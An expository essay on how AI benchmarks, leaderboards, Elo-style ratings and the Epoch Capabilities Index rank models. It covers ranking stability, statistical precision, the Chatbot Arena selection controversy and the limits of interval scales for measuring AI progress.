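The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has turned a similar observation about test items into a general thesis. In an essay published by his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that the order of models usually survives a change of dataset, while their accuracies don't, even when the datasets are similar. He concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. (The essay announced Hardt's 2025 book of the same title.)

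The classic evidence is about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that image-recognition models must sort into categories such as dog breeds. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, copying the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to pick out the images that showed each category. They then ran models from about a decade of research on the old and new sets.

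"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on new test sets built to resemble the originals. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 one. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain the ImageNet drops, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on 10,000 images is at most about ±1 point.

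But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A lead of 5 points on the old test set became a lead of about 5.5 points on the new one.

One possible cause of the drop was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had been tuning models against the same images for years. Later models had been tuned more, so they should have lost the most accuracy on new images, and the slope of the line should have been below 1. It was above 1 on both benchmarks. Recht and colleagues point out that the experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that wouldn't affect the ranking.

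Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test the effect of image selection, they assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. The images in all three were correctly labelled, but the sets differed in how many workers had recognised the category in each image. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least agreement among workers, 3.2 points lower on the middle one and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most. This 14-point spread is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models designed to match it. A model's accuracy on "photographs of this kind" therefore means little unless someone specifies how to select the photographs.

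Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how levels can move so much while the order stays put. Every image i has a difficulty τ, every model j has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

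The test set affects this formula only through μ and σ, which are the same for every model, and accuracy always rises with s. A harder test set therefore lowers every accuracy but can't change the models' order. For example, if two systems score 80% and 77%, raising the average difficulty enough to subtract 0.4 from the number inside Φ lowers their accuracies to about 67% and 63%. Each accuracy falls by 13 or 14 points, while the lead grows by less than one point.

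They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that each model has a single skill and each image a single difficulty. The system that was better at programming and the one better at law each had two skills, so their ranking depended on the mix of questions.

Hardt's essay also reports that rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, which in turn carry over to many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

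This evidence is limited, though, because the models that Recht and colleagues tested were very unequal, with original ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%. It's easy to reproduce the order of models that are 20 points apart. At the top, where the differences were small, the first-placed model fell to third on the new test set and the fourth-placed one rose to first. The thesis is therefore less useful for choosing among the best few models than for tracking ten years of progress.

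Second, ImageNot retrained every architecture on the same new data and showed that the ranking of architectures carries over. This is a weaker result than showing that a ranking of finished models carries over. Evaluators receive language models already trained, on data that differ between developers.

### Why a difference can be more precise than a level

Sharing the same items also removes much of the chance error from a comparison. If a test happens to include too many easy items, both scores will be too high, and the excess largely cancels when we subtract one from the other. For the scores A and B of two systems,

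Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two systems tend to get the same items right.

Suppose system A scores 80% and system B scores 77% on the same 1,000 items. Their standard errors are 1.26 and 1.33 points. If their results were uncorrelated across items, the covariance would be zero, and the standard error of the difference would be √(1.26² + 1.33²) ≈ 1.84 points. If the correlation is 0.7, the covariance is 0.7 × 1.26 × 1.33 ≈ 1.18, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.60 + 1.77 − 2.36) ≈ 1.01 points.

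Sorting the items by who got them right makes the reason clearer:

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 616 items | 734 items |
| Only A right | 184 | 66 |
| Only B right | 154 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 46 | 164 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.84 points | 1.01 points |
| A's 3-point lead in standard errors | 1.6 | 3.0 |

A leads by 30 items in both columns. In the first, the systems disagree on 338 items, and if they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. In the second, they disagree on only 102, and the probability is about 3 in 1,000. To match the second column's precision with separate sets of items for A and B, an evaluator would need about 3,300 items for each.

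With a correlation of 0.7, the difference between A's and B's scores is also more precise than either score. If the two scores have equal variances, this happens only when the correlation is above 0.5, and with no correlation the difference is less precise than either score. Readers can't work out the covariance from just the two scores and their error bars, so evaluators who want others to compare systems should publish the results for each item.

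The calculation also assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. Items often come in groups, and then it matters whether the claim is about these groups or about others like them. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares 21 speech-recognition models (210 pairs) on 50 languages and simulates new test sets by drawing 5,000 times from the existing data. When only the speakers within each language were redrawn, 201 of the 210 pairs kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws. When the languages were redrawn too, the number fell to 183. One model, w2v-BERT 2.0, stayed ahead of OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 in 91% of these draws, which leaves a fair chance that Whisper would win on another 50 languages. The top model stayed first in 99% of the draws.

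More precision doesn't remove a bias that affects the two systems unequally. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 items had leaked into A's training data, and that A would otherwise have got them wrong. Without the leak, A would have scored 76% instead of 80% and come second. Yet its measured 3-point lead is 3.0 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 items and the same share of leaked ones, the lead would be about 30 standard errors from zero, and the order would still be wrong.

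### Unequal preparation

Leaked test items are only the most blatant kind of unequal preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what they call *training on the test task*, in which a developer trains a model on material similar to the test without necessarily including the test items. They argue that this can explain why one family of models seems better than another, and propose correcting for it by giving every model the same extra training on relevant data before the test.

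Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used this correction to check Hardt's thesis on language models. They tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of subjects such as reading, common sense, science and mathematics. They then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each of these on the benchmark it was trained for.

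To compare rankings they used *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if they disagree about half the pairs. Before fine-tuning, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they disagreed about roughly 24% of the pairs. Even benchmarks of the same skill often disagreed, and the average among those for mathematics was 0.55. After fine-tuning, the overall average rose to 0.76, which means disagreement fell to about 12% of the pairs, and the average for mathematics rose to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

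The first result is evidence against the claim that rankings carry over, at least for language models tested as released. The second suggests that unequal preparation is a large part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence that the fine-tuning didn't itself impose the new order, for instance by favouring models that adapt easily. They ranked the models by how well they predicted recent text before any fine-tuning. For base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78). For models trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, so the evidence covers only part of the sample.

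The result is also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading systems. Some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results; for example, it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. The agreement may therefore hold only for tests on which fine-tuning works.

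Whether unequal preparation counts as an error depends on the claim being made. If a company needs a model to do exactly what the test contains and will use it without further training, a model already trained on similar tasks really is better for that purpose. If the company plans to train the model further on its own task, the ranking after fine-tuning is more relevant. That ranking is stable, but it measures what Zhang and colleagues call *potential*, not how well the models perform without further training. They say that measuring potential complements ordinary testing rather than replacing it.

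### Near the ceiling

Rankings also become uninformative when every system scores close to 100%, which evaluators call *saturation*. On ARC-AGI-3, the scores of Astra's six effort settings spanned 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 points in the Provider Adapter harness. The order also changed, with "high" 1.3 points ahead of "max", but that lead is too small to show that less reasoning is better.

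Suppose that one system makes 6 mistakes on 1,000 items and another makes 10, and that they never miss the same item. The first system leads by 0.4 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is also 0.4 points, so the result doesn't establish which system is better. Even a handful of faulty items could account for most of the mistakes.

In this case the absolute scores remain more informative than the ranking. Both systems can do about 99% of these tasks, which may be useful to know, but the test can no longer show which is better.

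### Making one ranking out of many tasks

Many benchmarks for language models combine dozens of tasks, so ranking the models requires a rule for combining their results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. *Cardinal* benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks, while *ordinal* benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task. Ordinal benchmarks usually calculate a *win rate*, the share of match-ups a model wins when it is compared with every other model on every task.

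Because a win rate depends on which other models are in the pool, adding a model can change the order of the models that were already there. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, to which they add a fourth model, D:

| Number of tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

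Without model D, A and B tie for first with 10 wins each, and C has 7. When D joins, B beats it on all nine tasks and A beats it on six. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though A, B and C are in the same order as before on every task and A still beats B on six of the nine.

This isn't a defect that a cleverer formula could remove. Zhang and Hardt adapt a famous theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and show that no ordinal benchmark can meet all of these conditions at once:

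1. It produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results, for any group of three or more models and with at least three tasks.
2. If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. No single task always decides the overall ranking.
4. The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Win rates violate the fourth condition, and the problem also shows up in real data. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, ranks them by win rate. When Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of its models on accuracy and then added the rest, the order within the top fifth changed.

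Averaging scores avoids this problem, since a model's average doesn't depend on other models. But averages are sensitive to changes in the tasks that shouldn't matter. Suppose that A scores 90% and 50% on two multiple-choice tasks, and B scores 60% and 75%. A leads on average, by 70% to 67.5%. Now suppose that half of the first task's answer key is replaced with random answers. With four options per question, any system will match a random answer a quarter of the time, so A's score on this task falls to 57.5% and B's to 42.5%. A is still ahead on the first task and B on the second, but B now leads on average, by 58.75% to 53.75%. The random answers shrank A's lead on the first task from 30 points to 15, so the task counted for less in the average.

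Zhang and Hardt measured this kind of sensitivity in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more the models' order varied across a benchmark's tasks, the more an irrelevant change could disturb the overall ranking. A benchmark made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable but no better than that task alone.

Later work suggests that the theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because real results don't come in every possible combination. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters. On world history, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete data, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than some. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth,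 behind two models it had been ahead of. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Deciding each pair of models by majority vote would prevent this, because a third model doesn't affect the vote between two others. But majority votes can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues show that cycles can't occur if the rankings being combined have certain structures. In one such structure, the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they checked, the results had this structure in all 57 subjects. In many cases no stable ranking will exist, but an evaluator can check for one before publishing.

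But win rates are harder to manipulate than average scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. On a set of 24 difficult tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model would need training on 22 tasks if the leaderboard used win rates, but only 13 if it used average scores. On MMLU, with 22 models, the figures were 44.5 and 16 of the 57 subjects. A large gain on one task can make up for mediocre results on several others when scores are averaged, but a win rate gives no extra credit for coming first by 40 points rather than by one.

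## Ratings and indices computed from a population of systems

A win rate counts a victory over a weak model the same as a victory over a strong one, so a model can look good because it met easy opponents. Rating systems correct for this by estimating the strength of every model at once. Capability indices apply nearly the same mathematics to benchmark scores, treating each benchmark as an opponent. A rating of 1300 or an index value of 150 is computed from the results of a whole population of systems, even though it looks like an absolute level.

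### From comparisons to ratings

The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. His law of comparative judgement, from 1927, derives a scale from choices between pairs:

1. Each time a judge considers an item, it makes an impression of a certain strength. The strength varies from one occasion to the next, in a normal distribution around the item's typical value μ.
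2. Given two items, the judge picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment.
3. If the impressions vary independently and equally for every item, with standard deviation σ, the judge picks A over B with probability Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/(σ√2)), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

An evaluator can also use this formula in reverse to estimate the gap between two systems from judges' choices. If judges pick A 64% of the time, the number inside Φ must be about 0.36, so A is about 0.36 units above B, where one unit is σ√2. The method works only if judges sometimes disagree, because if everyone always picked A, any large gap would fit the results.

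In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked with a simpler formula, which gives each competitor a positive strength π:

P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B).

The odds that A beats B are then π_A to π_B. If A wins 64 of 100 contests with B, the best estimate of that ratio is 64/36, or about 1.78. If B beats a third model, C, at the same rate, the formula puts A's odds of beating C at 1.78 × 1.78 ≈ 3.16, or a 76% chance, even if the two have never been compared. With many models, no set of strengths matches every result exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable.

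Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the ratings that chess players use. In their usual modern form, they are Bradley–Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Elo's method also updates a player's rating after each game by adding K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With K = 32, a player rated 1300 gains about 11.5 points for beating a player rated 1200, or drops about 20.5 for losing. This suits chess because players get better and worse.

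Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It first rated models with Elo's method and later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes together, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The ratings still look like chess ratings, and people often call them Elo scores.

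### What a rating difference means

Suppose model A has a rating of 1300 and model B has a rating of 1200. Then (1200 − 1300)/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56, so A should beat B with probability 1/1.56, or 64%. If both ratings rise by 500 points, to 1800 and 1700, the difference is still 100 and the probability is still 64%. Adding 500 to every rating in the table changes none of the predictions, so an evaluator could not determine from any number of votes which table is correct.

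The votes determine the differences between ratings, which correspond to ratios of winning odds, but not the ratings' overall level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that the underlying strengths, unlike the ratings, have meaningful ratios. If a system's strength π doubles, its odds of winning double against every opponent, and a strength of zero would mean always losing. Doubling a rating has no such meaning because the zero of the rating scale is set by convention.

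The odds derived from ratings are only the odds that one system will beat another, and they don't show whether either is good enough to use. Suppose a panel of accountants votes on pairs of answers from three chatbots that answer questions about tax law. In one case, every answer is correct and the accountants vote for the clearest. In another, every answer would get the client fined, and they vote for the one that would lead to the smallest fine. If the votes split the same way, the ratings are identical, so the top chatbot could have a rating of 1300 in both cases even though nobody should use it in the second.

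The panel could add answers by a qualified accountant to the pool. If she and the top chatbot split their contests evenly, the chatbot is probably fine. If she wins 99 times out of 100, the chatbot is about 800 points behind her. Including her makes the table much more useful, but only because the reader already knows how good an accountant is.

A rating gap also depends on how small a difference the judges can detect. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will often hire Bob. Elo ratings based on who gets hired would put Alice far ahead with the first employer and only slightly ahead with the second. Thurstone's formula represents this effect with σ. If judges' impressions became half as variable, a 100-point lead would grow to about 200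 points, even though neither competitor had changed.

### Who is in the pool

If a single strength per model explained all the results, a model's rating would hardly depend on which other models were in the pool. Adding opponents would make the estimates more precise without biasing them. The choice of pool starts to matter when preferences are circular, for example when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

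Suppose that each pair of models gets the same number of votes, and that A gets 70% of the votes against B, B gets 70% against C, and C gets 70% against A. Each model wins half of its votes overall, so all three get the same rating. Then B's developer enters a near-copy of B, which ties with B and does as well as B against the others. A now usually beats two of its three opponents, and C usually loses to two of its three. The best-fitting ratings put A 35 points above B and its copy, and C 35 points below them. By these ratings, A should get about 60% of the votes against C, but C still gets 70% against A.

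None of the models has improved or worsened. Near-copies would be harmless if preferences were transitive, so the size of this effect depends on how often voters' preferences form cycles. The HELM results on formal logic contained such a cycle, though among performance measures rather than voters.

Removing models can also change the order of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. The first 1,000 contests were mostly of the first kind, and the next 1,000 gradually shifted towards the second. When D was removed after the first 1,000 contests, B and C ranked higher, and A and D lower, than when D stayed. D's earlier defeats still counted, but it had no chance to win on the later tasks.

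The numbers in this simulation are invented, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on Chatbot Arena, but the conditions for it exist there. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, compared with the 47 that the site officially listed as retired.

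In the extreme case, removals split the pool into two groups with no contests between them. The evaluator could then add 500 points to every model in one group without changing how well the ratings fit the votes, so the data wouldn't identify even the rating difference between models in different groups. The same problem arises if the groups do meet but one wins every contest between them, because the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

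### Choosing which version to publish

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that Chatbot Arena let developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and then publish only one. In the run-up to Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

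A developer that tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest rating can gain in two ways. Each version's measured rating contains chance error, and the highest rating is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. The versions may also differ in quality, in which case the developer has found a better one.

To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Most of the team worked at Cohere, which makes these models and competes with the companies it was criticising.)

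LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the two identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals, so there was no evidence of a difference between them. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Both entries had an error of roughly 20 points either way, and a developer who is allowed to keep the higher of two such results will gain about 6 points on average from luck alone.

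The two sides also disagree about how much testing many versions would help. Singh and colleagues simulated this too, but their paper gives the gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with the Arena, because it drew numbers from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

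LMArena is probably right that the effect of luck fades, because fresh votes for the published version aren't part of the selection and so pull its rating back towards its true strength. But fresh votes don't remove a real difference between versions. If the true strengths of a developer's versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will be about 31 points above their average, however many new votes are cast.

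LMArena approves of developers testing several versions of a model and publishing the best, since the site helps them find it. The published rating is then accurate for the published model, but it is a poor guide to which company builds better models if one had 27 attempts and another had one. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public reply did not address this point, and that the practice gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking. LMArena says that every developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

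### Judging answers in pairs or one at a time

Instead of voting on pairs of open-ended answers, a judge, human or machine, can score each answer on its own from 1 to 5 against a written description of each score. This gives an absolute result ("the average answer scored 4, which means correct with minor omissions") that doesn't change when another system is added to the test.

Comparing answers in pairs can reveal differences that single scores miss. Two good answers will often both get a 4 on a five-point scale, but a judge who sees them side by side may notice that one is slightly better. Pairwise comparison also keeps differences in judges' strictness from favoring one system. If a strict judge scores A's answers and a lenient one scores B's, B may come out ahead undeservedly, whereas a judge who sees both answers is equally strict with each. Single scores have the same benefit if every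 judge scores every system. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Twenty systems produce 20 answers to a prompt, which form 190 pairs, although a rating method doesn't need all of them.

When judges compare answers in pairs, a small preference can create a large gap in ratings. If two systems give equally correct answers and judges choose the longer one 70% of the time, the wordier system will end up 147 Elo points ahead. A judge who scores each answer separately for correctness alone might give both full marks, although wordiness can affect these scores too.

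An experiment by Singh and colleagues illustrates how much a model's win rate in pairwise comparisons can rise without a matching gain on another test. They fine-tuned the same small model on three data mixtures, in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the data came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts that resemble the Arena's. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, which has a fixed answer key, did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The two tests also contain different questions, so they differ in more than whether answers are compared in pairs or scored singly. LMArena objects that using an AI judge on these 500 prompts is not the same as the Arena, where people vote.

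A voting site could recover some of the missing information by adding a "both are bad" button. But if the site counts these votes as ties, they affect the ratings exactly as "both are good" votes would.

### Benchmarks as opponents

Many pairs of AI systems have never been compared head-to-head by voters, and many have never been run on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common.

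*Item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, offers a way round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a version of it to put AI models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ now stands for the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, rather than a standard deviation. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Except for α and the choice of units, this is Elo's formula with the benchmark as the second player.

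The method can compare models that share no test. Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark, model Y has taken only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model, Z, has taken both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, these scores put Z 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder, and Y is 3 units more capable than X. This comparison depends entirely on Z and the assumed slopes.

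Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduced the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to a growing collection that covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The scores can't fix the numbers on this scale. Replace every C with kC + δ, every D with kD + δ, and every α with α/k, where k is any positive number and δ is any number at all. Then

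(α/k)((kC + δ) − (kD + δ)) = (α/k) × k(C − D) = α(C − D),

so every expected score is the same as before. In their paper, Ho and colleagues removed this freedom by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and GPT-5 came out at about 2.6. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Epoch AI could just as well have scored its two anchor models 0 and 20 instead of 130 and 150, so the ratio of their scores means no more than a ratio of Celsius temperatures. Epoch's *Methodology* notes that these two scores have no uncertainty because Epoch sets them by definition. Every other model's error range describes the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

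These anchors are members of the population, unlike the bar that once defined the metre. They fix the zero and the unit, but the other scores still depend on the rest of the pool. When Epoch adds models or results, it refits everything, and a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Two indices with the same anchors can also be different scales. According to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

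### Unequal slopes

A 100-point lead on the Elo scale means the same odds against every opponent. A 10-point lead on the ECI doesn't mean the same thing on every benchmark, because slopes differ. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
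| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

You would expect a steep slope if all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a benchmark is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level, and insensitive everywhere else. A benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty covers a wider range of ability but is less sensitive to small differences within it.

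The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch studied the case in which all slopes are equal. If we take the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, the formula becomes log-odds = α(C − D), and the difference between two test-takers on the same item is

α(C_A − D) − α(C_B − D) = α(C_A − C_B).

The difficulty D has canceled out, so if α is also the same for every item, the comparison of A with B doesn't depend on which items they take. By the same argument, the comparison of two items doesn't depend on who takes them. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*. It is a strong kind of independence for a comparative result, because the other members of the population no longer affect it.

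When benchmarks have different slopes, the same lead in ECI changes the odds of success by different amounts. A lead of 10 points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is harder also depends on the model's ECI. A model at 140 scores lower on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 scores lower on WeirdML.

If A's lead over B in log-odds is twice B's lead over C on one benchmark, it is also twice as large on every other benchmark, because α multiplies both leads equally. The index is therefore an interval scale in the sense that the formula fixes everything except the zero and the unit. Both claims depend on the formula being right.

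### The case against equal intervals

People who say that AI progress is speeding up, or that the newest model was a small step, need an interval scale of capability, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. Lewis argues that nobody has one. Inferring capability from a score depends on how closely the score tracks whatever the test measures, and how closely that tracks what the reader cares about. Rough relationships are enough for a ranking, because a model that does better on a maths test is probably better at maths, but an interval scale requires both relationships to be almost exact.

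The ECI's intervals depend on the assumed curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% are each one unit. On a straight line, the first rise would be about one and a half times the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

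With enough data, one could in principle tell which curve fits best. Chess organisations replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI benchmarks, Lewis says, scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show which curve is right.

He thinks this is a fairly minor problem because the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index.

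A ranking is a very poor measure of progress, and Lewis uses it to introduce what he sees as the bigger problem, which is that the apparent speed of progress depends on the release schedule. If a company published a powerful unreleased model in one step, the top rank would rise by one. If it published a hundred small improvements on the way to the same model, the top rank would rise by a hundred.

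Benchmarks could distort the index in a similar way, because people design them to tell current models apart. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark was more sensitive to tiny differences than the last, scores would keep climbing as if progress had not slowed. The slopes in the formula are meant to correct for this, but they can do so only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Mokken scaling drops that assumption and requires only that more capable models tend to score higher, but it yields only an order, so any stretching of the scale that preserves the order fits equally well.

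Lewis applies this to an apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI later reported that the leading score had risen by 14 ECI points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

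Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. He suggests that the new tests shifted the scale towards what reasoning models do best, and that this explains some or all of the acceleration. He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may simply be more sensitive and the formula may have accounted for that correctly. Ho and colleagues' own evidence also leaves some doubt about the acceleration, because their detection method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average when they tested it on artificial data with no acceleration.

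Lewis doesn't think better statistics alone would solve the problem. One could build a proper Rasch scale from benchmarks with equal slopes, but its units would be log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and these could relate to being good at maths in almost any way that preserves order. Relaxing the scale's assumptions would mean giving up those units. He concludes that it is usually better to ask about specific outcomes, such as security incidents or what customers pay for an upgrade.

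### What Epoch uses the index for

Epoch AI concedes part of this in its *FAQ*, which calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models. The *FAQ* also warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. Epoch and Lewis disagree over the *FAQ*'s claim that the scale is linear in one respect: in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

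The claim that intervals between scores measure how impressive an advance is looks weak. In one version of Ho and colleagues' analysis, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many people were less impressed by the later step. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the models released in between, or that the early data were too sparse. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals never measured impressiveness.

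Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives three reasons for having an index: individual benchmarks saturate, models often have no benchmark in common, and success on a hard benchmark should count for more than success on an easy one. A plain average of available scores addresses none of these. For example, it can rank a model tested only on easy benchmarks above a better model tested only on hard ones.

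The index's formula also reproduces scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and repeated the analysis 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no single benchmark drives the trend. The repetitions don't resolve Lewis's objection, because they all used the same curve and drew on the same generation of tests.

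A single number per model also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than their index values implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse. How questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects which model leads. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even though the questions and answers were the same.

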